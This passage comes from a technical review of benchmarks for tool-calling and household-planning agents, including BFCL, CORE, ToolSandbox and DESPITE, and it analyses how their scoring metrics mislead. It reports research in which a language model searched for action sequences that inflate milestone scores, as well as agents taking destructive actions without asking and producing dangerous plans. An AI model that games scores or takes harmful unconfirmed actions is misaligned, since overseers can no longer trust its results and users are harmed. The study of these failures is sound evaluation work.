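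Bhat and colleagues attribute these failures to a checker that compares exact sequences of calls, but this conflicts with the code that Kovalenko and Redchych describe, which does not penalize extra calls. The response check better explains the first two cases. A list of tickets is a different result from a single ticket, and a search from inside a folder can return the same files under different paths. In the flight case, the extra login may have changed the stored account data, but the lookups alone should not have caused a failure.

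To fix the problem with the ticket, the benchmark would need a rule for deciding when one response contains the information in another. Allowing more sequences of calls would not help, since the checker never compares sequences.

The review raised every system's score, but by different amounts. The table lists each system's automated score on the basic conversations in version 4, followed by its score after human review.

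| Model | Model alone | Model with Forethought |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 62.0% → 73.0% | 73.0% → 91.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 70.0% → 75.0% | 70.5% → 89.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 61.0% → 69.5% | 64.0% → 90.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 46.5% → 61.5% | 70.5% → 87.5% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 38.5% → 56.0% | 67.0% → 85.5% |

The average gain was 11.4 points for the models alone and 19.7 points for the same models with Forethought. With Kimi K2.6, Forethought's advantage grew from half a point to 14 points. Forethought checks prerequisites before it acts, so it may produce more of the setup steps that BFCL penalises. But reviewers who wanted the system to do well could have produced the same pattern. Bhat and colleagues do not claim that the annotators were independent of Forethought's development, and nobody has independently audited the corrected labels. Because the review changed the order of a few pairs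 of systems, the team reports both sets of scores and treats the automated ones as its main results.

The annotators also reviewed only failures, so their review could raise scores but not lower them. A balanced review would include a sample of passes, which might contain the unrequested deletions that Kovalenko and Redchych counted. In July 2026, the company behind Forethought also published a wider audit of tool-calling benchmarks, which found errors in BFCL's references.

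### Agents that ask first

BFCL can also wrongly fail cautious agents. The user's messages in its conversations are fixed in advance, so an agent that asks "Shall I delete this file?" and waits never gets an answer. If the reference makes a call in that turn, the agent fails. In the basic conversations, 322 of the 734 reference turns delete something, contact someone, spend money or do something similar, always without asking the user first.

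In earlier work, Kovalenko and Redchych trained a model to confirm such actions, and it lost about 1.5 points on BFCL's multi-turn tasks. For *CAREFUL-Bench*, they added a simulated user who answers questions according to fixed rules. Claude Haiku 5.5's average rose from 49.1% to 53.5%, while most other models' averages barely changed.

Haiku gained mainly because it could get answers to its clarifying questions. Models very rarely asked for permission. Of the 712 conversations that require a destructive call, no model completed more than six with every such call confirmed. BFCL's fixed user therefore does little to lower current models' scores for asking permission, but it gives developers a reason not to train models to ask.

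### Agents that never answer

Some BFCL tasks test whether an agent can abstain. In these tasks, none of the available functions fits the request, so the correct output contains no call. They are useful because an agent that always calls a function will sometimes do the wrong thing.

The test produces false passes rather than the false failures described above, since an agent that cannot call functions at all gets full marks. Sassella, Chizzola and colleagues (2026) point out in *Benchmarking EngGPT2-16B-A3B against Comparable Italian & International Open-source LLMs* that models that stay silent score well on it. Suppose a benchmark averages one abstention category with the four single-turn categories described earlier. An agent that never calls anything scores 100% on abstention and 0% on the other four, for an average of 20%. A weak agent that attempts calls could easily score less.

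ProactiveMobile's false trigger rate has the same weakness and a similar remedy, which is to report abstention alongside the success rate on tasks that need a call. BFCL's multi-turn tasks go further and combine the two. When a function is missing, the agent passes the conversation only if it abstains in one turn and acts correctly in the others. In tests by Kovalenko and Redchych, Phi-4-mini, whose output contained no call that the software could read, scored 0% on all four variants.

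### The case for strict matching

Syntax matching doesn't require running the functions, which Patil and colleagues give as the reason BFCL can cover thousands of them. Agarwal and colleagues chose the same approach for more than 150,000 tasks, many of which involve private services they could not have called.

It also needs no judge. Agarwal and colleagues tried using a strong language model to label calls and found that it often accepted subtly wrong values. In one of their examples, a user wants to buy 150 shares. Changing "Buy" to "Sell" reverses the order, and adding a zero makes it ten times larger. A list of accepted values catches both errors every time. They also rejected BLEU because a call with its values in the wrong places can still share most of its text with the reference.

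If an agent misspells a function's name, leaves out a required parameter or supplies text where the program needs a number, the call will usually fail in real software, so it is reasonable for the checker to reject it. But the checker is stricter than real software in other cases. Software fills in default values, and many services accept several date formats.

Maintainers usually correct the references as people find errors. Gorilla's January 2025 release notes list about 20 changes to tasks or reference answers. Correcting the references keeps the matching rule simple, but scores from before and after a correction are not strictly comparable, so a published score should include the release as well as the version.

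Strict matching always produces the same result for the same output, but a model's output can vary between runs. When Kovalenko and Redchych compared runs of the same open model under conditions that made no measurable difference, between 22 and 147 of the 800 conversations switched between pass and fail. A lead of one or two points in a single run is therefore weak evidence that one agent is better than another.

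## Earth-Agent: partial credit for a sequence of calls

BFCL gives no partial credit, but many other benchmarks do. There are several ways to calculate it, and each overlooks a different kind of mistake.

*Earth-Agent* (Feng, Lv and colleagues, 2025) gave language models 104 tools for analysing satellite data and tested them on 248 tasks about subjects such as temperature and vegetation. Experts solved each task with a short program, and the tool calls in that program form the reference sequence. The average solution has 5.4 steps.

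The benchmark scores the calls as well as the final answer, because a right answer does not prove that the model did the analysis. Models answered about 37% of the questions correctly without tools. With tools, LLaMA-4 answered 44.9% correctly, but on average it used only 16.5% of the tools in the reference.

### A prefix score that ignores extra calls

One of the benchmark's scores is called Tool-Exact-Match. Let ℓ be the number of calls, counted from the start, whose function names match the reference before the first difference. Let g be the number of calls in the reference. Then

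Tool-Exact-Match = ℓ / g

If the reference has four calls and the agent goes wrong at the fourth, the score is 3/4. If the agent makes all four correctly and then adds more calls, the score is still 4/4, no matter how many it adds.

Feng and colleagues blame low scores on models that "introduce irrelevant steps". This explanation can only apply to steps added before the end of the reference sequence. One irrelevant call at the start reduces the score to 0, but adding any number of them at the end does not lower it.

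Zhang, Hafez and Alanwar (2026), in *Cross-View Correspondence Is a Measurement Intervention*, proposed a simple repair. With p calls in the agent's output,

repaired score = ℓ / max(p, g)

The output with four extra calls now gets 4/8, or 0.5. An agent that makes three correct calls and stops still gets 3/4. The repaired score is 1 only if the two sequences of names are identical.

Zhang and colleagues audited published results by applying the repair to 59 tasks with ordinary colour images. The results cover 13 models, each with and without step-by-step instructions. Of the 1,532 outputs, 218 (14%) had a perfect score but did not match the reference exactly. The repair reversed nine of the 325 comparisons between pairs of entries. It also moved GPT-4o without instructions into first place, ahead of DeepSeek-V3.1 with instructions, whichever single task the team left out.

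Zhang and colleagues had settled on the repair and the analysis before they looked at the outputs. In a later check on 203 tasks from the whole benchmark, only 5.7% of outputs falsely received perfect scores, but the repair reversed 18 comparisons and again put GPT-4o first.

"Falsely perfect" is meant narrowly here, since the audit did not examine whether the extra calls did any harm. Analysing an image a second time usually does none. GPT-5 made 2.4 times as many calls as the reference on average and had the highest final accuracy without instructions, 66.0%. DeepSeek-V3.1 had a better Tool-Exact-Match, 48.5% against GPT-5's 45.0%, but answered only 51.4% of the questions correctly. The repair makes the score fit its name but does not make it a good guide to which model answers correctly.

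### Five kinds of partial credit on one task

Suppose a user asks a phone assistant: "Move my train ticket from Friday to Saturday and tell Ana". The reference has four calls:

1. `search_trains(Saturday)`
2. `cancel_ticket(Friday)`
3. `book_ticket(Saturday)`
4. `send_message(Ana, "I arrive on Saturday")`

If the railway lets each customer hold only one ticket, trying to book a new one before cancelling the old one causes an error and changes nothing. The agent can still make its next call.

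The table compares five kinds of score and includes both the original and repaired forms of the prefix score. As before, p is the number of calls in the output and g is the number in the reference.

- **Prefix** works as described above, but here a call matches only if its parameters match too. Earth-Agent reports this stricter version as parameter accuracy.
- **Name F1** compares the sets of function names, as in ProactiveMobile.
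- **Common subsequence** finds the largest number of calls, L, that occur in the same order in both sequences, with gaps allowed. The score is 2L / (p + g), the same form as Chain F1.
- **Edit similarity** is Levenshtein similarity with whole calls in place of characters.
- **Best pairing** matches each call with at most one identical reference call, in any order, so that the number of pairs, k, is as large as possible. The score is 2k / (p + g).

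| Agent's calls | Prefix | Repaired prefix | Name F1 | Common subsequence | Edit similarity | Best pairing | Result for the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looks up current bookings, then makes all four calls | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.89 | As requested |
| Makes all four calls, then cancels the Saturday ticket | 1.00 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.89 | No ticket |
| Tries to book before cancelling | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 1.00 | No ticket |
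| Books Sunday instead of Saturday | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | Wrong ticket |
| Forgets to message Ana | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.86 | Right ticket, Ana not told |
| Stops after cancelling | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.67 | No ticket |

Only the first attempt does what the user asked, but no score ranks it above all the others. The original prefix score does not penalize the final cancellation. Name F1 misses the Sunday ticket because it ignores parameters. Best pairing does not penalize calls made in the wrong order, which in this task leaves the user without a ticket.

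The other two scores drop for every mistake in the table, but they don't reflect how serious it is. Edit similarity is 0.75 both for booking the wrong day and for leaving out the message. The common subsequence score is 0.89 both for a harmless look-up and for cancelling the new ticket, because each adds one call.

Arora, Avaiya and colleagues (2026) use best pairing in AuditKIT, an evaluation library they describe in *A Unified Evaluation Spine for LLMs and Agentic Systems*. When they reviewed the code of other tools, they found that several, including BFCL, pair calls greedily, accepting the first match they find. Greedy pairing can reject a correct output when one call fits two references.

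For example, suppose the two reference calls are a search for Saturday trains and a search for first-class Saturday trains, and the rules allow the agent's calls to include extra parameters. A first-class search satisfies both references, while a plain search satisfies only the plain one. If the agent makes the first-class search first, a greedy program may pair it with the plain reference. The agent's plain search is then left unmatched, and F1 is 0.5. The best pairing matches both calls and gives an F1 of 1.

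Arora and colleagues also compared pairing F1 with an all-or-nothing score for two Qwen2.5 models, using 100 BFCL questions that require several calls and offer several functions. The 7-billion-parameter model had an F1 of 0.905 and got every call right on 80% of the questions, compared with 0.897 and 81% for the 14-billion-parameter model. These differences are too small to rank the models, but each model's F1 was about ten points higher than its all-or-nothing score.

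When several routes are valid, AuditKIT can score the output against the one that fits best. Arora and colleagues call this an optimistic measure and say that none of these scores establishes that the agent completed the task.

### When identical calls can swap places

Pairing causes a further problem if the program then uses the pairs to measure order. Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *M³-Bench*, do this for agents that work with images and 232 tools. Their program turns each call into text, embeds it and compares calls to the same tool by cosine similarity. It then chooses the pairing with the highest total similarity. The order score looks at every two pairs of calls that come from different steps in both sequences:

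order consistency = 1 − (reversed pairs / comparable pairs)

Suppose a correct sequence makes the same call, `generate_slide()`, in steps 1 and 2, and is scored against itself. If the program matches each call with the one in the same step, nothing is reversed and the score is 1. If it matches them crosswise, the only comparable pair is reversed and the score is 0. Both pairings have the same total similarity, so the metric doesn't determine which one the program uses.

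Zhang and colleagues found this in M³-Bench's data. For one medical task, comparing the reference sequence with itself allowed 32 equally good pairings, and the order score ranged from 0 to 1 depending on which pairing was used. Another score, which measures whether the agent splits up calls that belong in one step, ranged from 0.43 to 1. The problem affected 14 tasks in the data released with the paper and 10 in the current data.

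Zhou and colleagues preferred this method to an LLM judge because a program gives repeatable results that others can check. For these tasks, however, the results depend on how the software breaks ties. Nobody knows whether this changed the model rankings, because the team did not release each model's outputs. The effect on the averages is probably small, since most of the roughly 200 tasks have no ties. An easy fix would be to choose the tied pairing that best preserves the order, because identical calls are interchangeable.

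Ties may matter more when developers use the pairing to set rewards in training. MatchTIR, one such method, rewards each call according to the reference call it is paired with. Zhang and colleagues generated 495 attempts with more than one call. In 93 of them, at least one call's reward differed by 0.1 or more between equally good pairings. The released code tends to favour the earlier call. The team did not measure whether this makes the trained agent worse.

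### CORE: a map of the allowed calls

A single reference sequence penalises every detour. Michelakis, Hadjiyiannis and Stamoulis (2025), in *CORE*, instead describe each task as a finite automaton: a set of states, with the calls allowed in each state and the state that each call leads to. The train task could look like this:

| State | Allowed call | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| Friday ticket | `cancel_ticket(Friday)` | No ticket |
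| No ticket | `book_ticket(Saturday)` | Saturday ticket |
| Saturday ticket | `send_message(Ana, "I arrive on Saturday")` | Finished |

Look-ups such as `search_trains` are allowed in every state and do not change the state. If a look-up is mandatory, the designers can give it its own state. The program records any call that the automaton does not allow in the current state as "harmful" and leaves the state unchanged.

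Before computing most of its scores, CORE removes the calls that are allowed but leave the state unchanged. It keeps the harmful ones. There are five measures:

- **Path correctness** is 1 − 2d / (a + b + d). Here a is the length of the trimmed sequence, b is the length of a valid path, and d is the edit distance between them. The program uses whichever valid path gives the highest score.
- **The order composite** is the average of path correctness and (1 + τ)/2, where τ is Kendall's τ for the calls found in both sequences. If fewer than two calls match, the order part is 0.5.
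- **Prefix criticality** starts at 1 and falls with each harmful call, most of all for early ones. Each position has β times the weight of the one before, with β between 0 and 1.
- **Harmful-call rate** is the share of the remaining calls that are harmful.
- **Efficiency** is the length of a valid path divided by the number of calls the agent made, including look-ups.

For four of the attempts above, with β = 0.5, the formulas give these values:

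| Agent's calls | Path correctness | Order composite | Prefix criticality | Harmful-call rate | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looks up bookings, then makes all four calls | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.60 |
| Makes all four calls, then cancels the Saturday ticket | 0.75 | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.25 | 0.60 |
| Tries to book before cancelling | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.29 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| Stops after cancelling | 0.33 | 0.42 | 1.00 | 0.00 | Undefined |

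Path correctness and the order composite both rank the successful attempt alone in first place, which none of the sequence scores did. But CORE counts no harm for the agent that cancels the ticket and stops, because cancelling was the correct call at that point and the harm comes from the missing booking afterward. Prefix criticality also counts the late cancellation as a minor fault, although that cancellation undoes the whole task.

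### What CORE found in small models

Michelakis and colleagues tested eight small models in 14 simulated settings, including a farm, a robotic arm and an office messaging system, with about ten tasks in each. They also ran BFCL's two checks, on the final state and on the responses. The results for four of the models show where the methods disagree.

| Model | Path correctness | Harmful calls per run | Efficiency | BFCL state check | BFCL response check |
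|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 0.81 | 1.39 | 0.75 | 79.8% | 79.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.74 | 1.25 | 0.59 | 80.5% | 70.1% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.51 | 0.72 | 0.26 | 49.3% | 15.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.46 | 4.13 | 0.29 | 68.3% | 76.7% |

Qwen2.5-7B does fairly well on both BFCL checks, but it makes about four calls per run that the automaton forbids. That is useful to know before letting it control a robot. If an agent makes a wrong bank transfer and later reverses it, the final balance can be right, but a network failure between the two calls would leave the money in the wrong account.

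The table also includes a comparison that reflects less well on CORE. Qwen2.5-0.5B makes the fewest harmful calls of the eight models, mainly because it gives up after fewer than two calls per run. It even scores higher than Qwen2.5-7B on path correctness, although it passes the response check far less often. A low harmful-call count therefore needs to be read alongside a success rate, as does ProactiveMobile's false trigger rate.

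Michelakis and colleagues point to legal compliance tasks, where agents passed BFCL's state check 100% of the time but had a path correctness of only 0.41. In one failure, an agent was supposed to verify that a policy was part of the terms of service before enforcing it, but didn't. However, BFCL requires an output to pass both its state check and its response check, and only 43.6% of these outputs passed the response check, so much of the difference comes from counting the state check alone.

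In another case, a robotic arm picked up a box without first opening its gripper, and the final state still looked right. CORE detected the missing step but gave the attempt a path correctness of 0.83 and an order composite of 0.92, which are high scores for a sequence that would probably fail on a real robot. A more realistic simulator would also have detected the error.

Some of the published examples do not follow the formulas. For an agent that sent the same message three times instead of once, the paper gives a path correctness of 0.50, but its formula gives 0.33. The software may therefore use rules that the paper does not describe.

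The method also takes work, since Michelakis and colleagues wrote and checked an automaton for every task. A valid approach that the designers overlooked would count as harmful, and this would happen often on a real phone with hundreds of apps.

### Milestones and forbidden events

An earlier benchmark avoided listing whole paths. Lu, Holleis and colleagues (2024), in *ToolSandbox*, a benchmark from Apple, defined milestones, which are events that must happen, and minefields, which are events that must not. In one task, the user wants to send a message while the phone's cellular service is off. There are four milestones:

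1. The settings show that cellular service is on.
2. The agent searches the contacts with the right parameters, before or after the first milestone.
3. The agent calls `send_message` with the right parameters, after both of these.
4. The message database contains the right number and roughly the right text.

The program scores how well each turn of the conversation matches each milestone, from 0 to 1. It then assigns turns to milestones to get the highest average score while keeping the required order. Extra calls don't lower the score, so the agent can try to send the message, see the error, turn on the service and try again.

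If any minefield occurs, the score for the whole task is 0. Lu and colleagues used minefields mainly for impossible tasks. In one, the agent could not find out the current time, so it should not have called a function that calculates the time until an event. GPT-4 made up the current time, called the function anyway, and scored 0.

*Rethinking the Role of Tool Graph Memory in Multi-Turn Tool Use* (2026) still uses ToolSandbox and, following an earlier method, counts any score above 0.55 as a success. If the four calls in the train task were the milestones, an agent that cancelled the Friday ticket, never booked another and told Ana it had booked one would score 0.75 and pass. Designers could prevent this with a minefield, but they would have to foresee the mistake.

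With milestones, an agent also gets credit for work it later undoes. An agent that books the Saturday ticket and then cancels it has still reached every milestone. In *PartHackBench*, Yang, Xie and Xiong (2026) measured how much this can inflate a score. For each of 18 tasks, they took an honest, unfinished attempt and had a language model look for a second sequence that ended with exactly the same conditions met but had temporarily met more of them.

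The model succeeded in 15 tasks. A score that kept credit for the best point reached gave the second sequence 0.25 more on average, although that sequence had achieved nothing extra by the end. The score also missed all 14 cases in which the agent reversed earlier progress. The result follows from how such a score works, and the sequences came from a model that was trying to exploit it, so they don't show how often ordinary agents do this.

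Scoring only the conditions that hold at the end removed the inflation and caught all 14 reversals. Two LLM judges did nearly as well, catching 10 and 12 of the reversals with an average inflation of about 0.02. Scoring the end state is clearly better for milestones that describe lasting conditions, such as having a ticket. Steps such as checking a policy before enforcing it still need their own milestones, because they may leave no trace in the end state. *From Evidence to Action* (2026) scores such steps directly, based on whether the agent established the relevant facts before it acted.

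### Should half a task earn half the marks?

The best argument for partial credit is that it separates near misses from total failures. Michelakis and colleagues compare two farm robots that both miss their goal. One makes a single wrong call at the end, while the other performs many unsafe operations. An all-or-nothing score is 0 for both, so a developer cannot tell which one needs only a small fix.

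*PartHackBench* measures this loss. On the honest attempts, the all-or-nothing score differed from the true share of conditions met by 0.54 on average. But all of those attempts were unfinished by design, so the score was always 0 and the average error equaled the average share of conditions met. The loss would be smaller in a test where agents finish most tasks.

Progress towards a goal can leave the user worse off. An agent that cancels the train ticket and then stops scores between 0.50 and 0.67 on the sequence scores, but the user can no longer travel on Friday. If the agent did nothing, it would score 0 on all of them, even though the user would still have a valid ticket.

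Scoring the end state doesn't solve this by itself. If the three conditions are that the Friday ticket is cancelled, the Saturday ticket is booked and Ana knows, the agent that stops after cancelling gets 1/3 and the idle agent gets 0. If the conditions are instead that the user has a ticket, the ticket is for Saturday and Ana knows, the idle agent gets 1/3 and the agent that stops after cancelling gets 0. The second ranking is the right one because the idle agent leaves the user with a ticket. Partial credit can work for such tasks only if designers base it on what the user values rather than on steps completed.

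It also helps to report different results separately. *AgentBoundary* (2026) gives each attempt one yes-or-no mark for whether the agent achieved the goal and another for whether it proposed or caused a forbidden side effect. Multi-Mission Tool Bench reports a partial-progress score alongside its other results, and *Beyond Self-Reflection* (2026), which uses that benchmark, warns that such a score is not interchangeable with full success.

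Anyone choosing an agent to act on a user's behalf should give more weight to the rates of full success and harm than to average progress. Suppose two agents each complete 60% of their tasks. One does nothing when it fails, so its average partial credit is 0.60. The other stops halfway when it fails, so its average is 0.80. If the tasks are like the train booking, most users would be better off with the first agent.

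## Household plans: whether a sequence can run

A sequence of calls can be mostly right and still stop at its first mistake. Researchers who use language models to plan for household robots can test for this in a simulator, which carries out each step in a virtual home and reports an error if the step is impossible.

### Plausible plans that could not run

In *Language Models as Zero-Shot Planners*, Huang, Abbeel and colleagues (2022) asked language models to plan everyday tasks without training them for it. They gave each model one sample task with its steps, followed by the name of a new task such as "make breakfast", and the model wrote the steps for the new task. The plans had to run in VirtualHome, a simulated household with 42 basic actions such as "walk" and "open".

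Each plan was judged on executability and correctness. A plan was executable if it used only actions and objects that the simulator recognised and no step broke a common-sense condition. For example, the agent could not take milk from a closed fridge. To measure correctness, ten people read the steps and said whether the steps would complete the task. A plan that makes the agent wander around the house is executable but rarely correct.

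Annotators judged the largest GPT-3 model's plans favourably 77.9% of the time, compared with 70.1% for programs that people had written in VirtualHome's own format. Yet only 7.8% of GPT-3's plans could run. Some used words outside the simulator's vocabulary, such as "microwave the chocolate milk". Others used ambiguous wording, such as "open TV" for "switch on TV".

Huang and colleagues then made the plans fit the simulator one step at a time.

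1. The planning model writes several candidates for the next step.
2. A sentence-embedding model compares each candidate with all 47,522 steps that the simulator allows, using cosine similarity.
3. A program picks the allowed step with the best score, which combines the similarity with how probable the candidate was according to the planning model.
4. The chosen step joins the plan, and the planning model continues from there. The plan ends early if no allowed step scores high enough.

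They also replaced the fixed sample task with the known task most similar to the new one. FingerTip 20K uses cosine similarity to score a finished suggestion, but this method uses it to repair the output before scoring, so a bad match puts the wrong action into the plan.

| Model | Executability | Rated correct by people | Overlap with human-written program |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, 175 billion parameters | 7.8% → 73.1% | 77.9% → 66.1% | 17.8% → 24.1% |
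| Codex, 12 billion parameters | 18.1% → 78.6% | 64.9% → 54.9% | 17.0% → 24.7% |

The embedding step was responsible for much of the rise in executability. Without it, the other changes brought GPT-3 only to 36.0%.

Correctness could fall at the same time because the allowed steps cover only what the simulator offers, a limit that free sentences don't have. "Brush teeth with toothbrush and toothpaste" combines several actions, and the embedding model was poor at finding a single step to replace such instructions. Other plans stopped too soon, partly because the simulator lacked an action they needed. GPT-3's average plan shrank from 9.7 steps to 7.4. A shorter plan has fewer steps that can fail but is more likely to leave something out.

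The fall in correctness is less certain than the rise in executability. The ratings have standard errors of about 5 to 8 points, and the falls were 10 and 12 points.

The last column of the table gives a text-based score, the length of the longest common subsequence of the generated and human-written programs divided by the length of the longer program. The repair raised this overlap because the repaired steps use the same fixed wording as the human-written programs, but human ratings fell. A team that relied on overlap alone would have concluded that the repair made the plans more correct. Overlap was also a poor guide because even two people's programs for the same task never overlapped by more than 49%.

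Executability can be just as misleading on its own. GPT-2, a much smaller and older model, produced executable plans 39.4% of the time, five times as often as GPT-3 did without repair. Most of GPT-2's executable plans repeated the sample plan, which was already executable, and did not address the new task.

### How the Embodied Agent Interface scores a plan

Huang and colleagues needed human raters because a task such as "make breakfast" had no definition of success that a program could check. In *Embodied Agent Interface*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) wrote such definitions for 338 instructions in VirtualHome and 100 tasks in BEHAVIOR, a second household simulator with longer tasks. Their benchmark tests several skills, including interpreting instructions and sequencing actions. In the sequencing test, the model receives the starting state, the goal and the available actions, and returns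 a list of actions.

A program first looks for three kinds of error in the text of the plan:

- **Parsing error:** the output does not follow the required format.
- **Hallucination:** the plan names an action or object that does not exist in the environment.
- **Argument error:** an action has the wrong number of parameters.

It then runs the actions in order. For each one, it makes up to four checks:

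1. If the object cannot be used in this way, as when the agent tries to open a shelf, the program records an affordance error.
2. If the action's effect is already true, as when the agent switches on a light that is on, it records an additional step.
3. If the action's preconditions hold, the action runs.
4. If a precondition does not hold but did hold earlier, the program records a wrong order. If it never held, the program records a missing step.

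Suppose a cup is on the table, the cupboard is closed and the agent's hands are empty. The goal requires the cup to be in the cupboard and the cupboard to be closed. The agent plans `grasp(cup)`, then `place_inside(cup, cupboard)`.

The format, names and parameters are fine, and the agent can pick up the cup. The second action passes the first two checks, because a cupboard can hold a cup and the cup is not inside yet. But the cupboard must be open, and it never has been during the plan. The program records a missing step and stops, leaving the cup in the agent's hand.

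Here is how that plan compares with some alternatives:

| Plan | Error | Runs to the end | Goal conditions met |
|---|---|---|---|
| `grasp(cup)`, `place_inside(cup, cupboard)` | Missing step | No | 1 of 2 |
| `open(cupboard)`, `close(cupboard)`, `grasp(cup)`, `place_inside(cup, cupboard)` | Wrong order | No | 1 of 2 |
| `open(cupboard)`, `grasp(cup)`, `place_inside(cup, cupboard)` | None | Yes | 1 of 2 |
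| `open(cupboard)`, `open(cupboard)`, `grasp(cup)`, `place_inside(cup, cupboard)`, `close(cupboard)` | Additional step | Apparently | 2 of 2 |
| `open(cupboard)`, `grasp(cup)`, `place_inside(cup, cupboard)`, `close(cupboard)` | None | Yes | 2 of 2 |

Adding `open(cupboard)` to the original plan makes it executable, but the agent then leaves the cupboard open. The missing `open` step had hidden this second omission. The share of conditions met stays at one half. An agent that did nothing would also meet half the conditions, because the cupboard started closed.

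It is unclear whether additional steps make a plan fail. Li and colleagues define them as actions that cannot be executed, but their results suggest that a plan can contain them and still count as executable. On BEHAVIOR, 69% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's plans ran, 25% had a missing step, 5% had a wrong order and 1% had an affordance error. These figures add up to 100%, so the 2% of plans with an additional step were apparently not counted as a separate group of failures. Not failing a plan for an additional step is sensible, since opening a cupboard that is already open does no harm.

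Other definitions differ between documents. *Action Sequencing*, a page of the benchmark's documentation, describes the execution success rate as the share of individual actions that succeed, but the published results fit the share of whole plans that run to the end. Under the paper's formal definition, a goal is met if the required state held at any point during the plan, while in its description of the scoring procedure, the state is checked at the end. An agent that put the cup away, closed the cupboard and then took the cup out again would pass only under the formal definition.

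Checking conditions works much better than comparing sequences when a task has many solutions. In the documentation's example, the agent has to put one candle, one cookie, one piece of cheese and one bow into each of four baskets. Each kind of item can be distributed among the baskets in 24 ways, so there are 24⁴, or 331,776, correct arrangements. The program accepts all of them, but an exact match with one reference plan would reject nearly all of them.

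The error labels can also help the agent. When Li and colleagues let GPT-4o plan again after feedback, the share of its BEHAVIOR plans that ran rose from 53% to 63%, and the share that reached the goal rose from 47% to 59%.

### How many plans run but miss the goal

*NeurIPS 2025 Foundation Models Meet Embodied Agents Challenge* (Bao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports results from a competition that used this benchmark with new, hidden test tasks. The table shows the share of action sequences that ran and the share that reached the goal. The first four rows are prize-winning teams. Gemini 2.5 Pro had no preparation for the benchmark.

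| System | VirtualHome: ran | VirtualHome: reached goal | BEHAVIOR: ran | BEHAVIOR: reached goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AxisTilted2 | 94.3% | 82.6% | 99.0% | 98.0% |
| SingaX | 92.0% | 81.9% | 91.0% | 85.0% |
| CtrlAct | 83.6% | 71.6% | 96.0% | 85.0% |
| nju-lamda12 | 84.9% | 73.5% | 91.0% | 81.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 81.9% | 67.6% | 80.0% | 72.0% |

On VirtualHome, the gap between the two rates is 10 to 14 points for every system. On BEHAVIOR, it ranges from 1 to 11 points. Typical causes in the original benchmark were forgetting part of the goal, such as turning on a laptop, and choosing a valid but wrong action, such as putting plywood next to the floor instead of on it.

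Plans that run but miss the goal account for a larger share of failures as plans become more executable. Assuming every successful plan also ran to the end, they made up 44% of Gemini's failures on VirtualHome and 67% of AxisTilted2's. That assumption is probably close but not exact. In the 2024 results, Cohere's Command R reached the goal on VirtualHome slightly more often than its plans ran (44.9% against 44.3%), perhaps because some plans reached the goal and then failed on an unnecessary later step.

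Smaller models still fail mainly because their plans cannot run. *Structured Self-Consistency* (Xu, Huang and Zhang, 2026) tested two models with 7 billion parameters on VirtualHome. Only 37.4% of Qwen2.5-7B's plans ran, and 32.5% reached the goal. The researchers then had the model write five plans, discarded any with an invalid format and chose the most common of the rest, treating equivalent plans as the same. This raised the two rates to 42.3% and 35.7%. For OpenPangu-7B, the same method raised the share of plans that ran from 17.7% to 34.1%, and the share that reached the goal from 14.4% to 32.6%.

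Neither model's plans became less correct as they became more executable, whereas those of GPT-3 and Codex apparently did in 2022. A likely reason is that this method selects a whole plan that the model wrote instead of replacing each step with the nearest permitted one.

### Learning the simulator's rules

Some of the competition's high scores came from fitting models closely to the evaluator. AxisTilted2 had a model write candidate answers, scored them with the official program and gave the model the error log so it could correct them, up to eight times per task. The team then trained its own models on the results. On BEHAVIOR, a model with only 0.6 billion parameters reached the goal in 98% of tasks. SingaX used error logs to write rules for its prompts, including "If CLOSED: OPEN before interacting", a rule that would have fixed the cup plan.

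Bao and colleagues conclude that the strongest models fail because human language leaves out steps that a simulator requires, not because the models lack general knowledge. "Put the milk in the fridge" doesn't mention walking to the fridge, opening the door or having a free hand. As with the merged steps in WorkflowPerturb, whether rejecting such an instruction is a false failure depends on whether a person or a robot will follow it.

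A model that has learned these rules is not necessarily better at planning in a real home. Both simulators use symbolic descriptions of objects, and a valid action always succeeds, whereas in a real home objects can slip and doors can jam. A robot may also have different preconditions for the same action, so a plan that runs in one simulator could fail in another.

### Executable, successful and dangerous

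If a plan runs, each of its actions was valid in the state of this simulator when it was executed. This does not show that the plan was the right thing to do, even if it reached the stated goal.

*Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks* (Zhang, Qu et al., 2026) tests this with a benchmark called DESPITE. In one example, the instruction is to put down a knife while a child is nearby. Placing the knife on the table achieves the goal but leaves it within the child's reach. Opening a drawer, putting the knife inside and closing the drawer achieves the same goal safely. The model is told that the child is there, but the instructions do not state that leaving the knife on the table is dangerous.

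The benchmark treats an action as dangerous only under particular conditions. For example, placing the knife on the table raises a danger counter only if a child is near the table. A plan is safe if the counter is still at zero when the plan ends, so the benchmark can judge safety without an LLM. Harmless extra actions do not affect the verdict.

Zhang and colleagues ran 23 models from 2025 or earlier on 1,044 of the harder tasks. Gemini 3 Pro Preview produced a plan that reached the goal in all but 0.4% of them, though its plans were dangerous in about 28%. GPT-5 at its highest reasoning setting was the safest model tested, but nearly one in five of its plans that reached the goal were still dangerous. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, just over half of such plans were dangerous.

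Larger models also improved much more at reaching the goal than at avoiding danger. Between Llama models with 3 billion and 405 billion parameters, the share of plans that reached the goal rose from 0.5% to 52.5%, while the share that avoided danger, whether or not the plan worked, rose only from 41.4% to 52.0%.

Like ToolSandbox's minefields, this test catches only the dangers that its designers foresaw.

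## Database queries and API chains: comparing what execution returns

To check a household plan, someone must first define the goal conditions for each task. Requests for information are simpler to test, because an evaluator can run both the agent's output and the reference answer and compare what they return. The output passes if the results are equal, however the agent wrote it.

Researchers used this test on database queries before they used it on agents. In a text-to-SQL task, a model turns a plain-language question into a query in SQL, the standard language for retrieving data from databases. The benchmark supplies a reference query for each question.

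### Spider's clause matching

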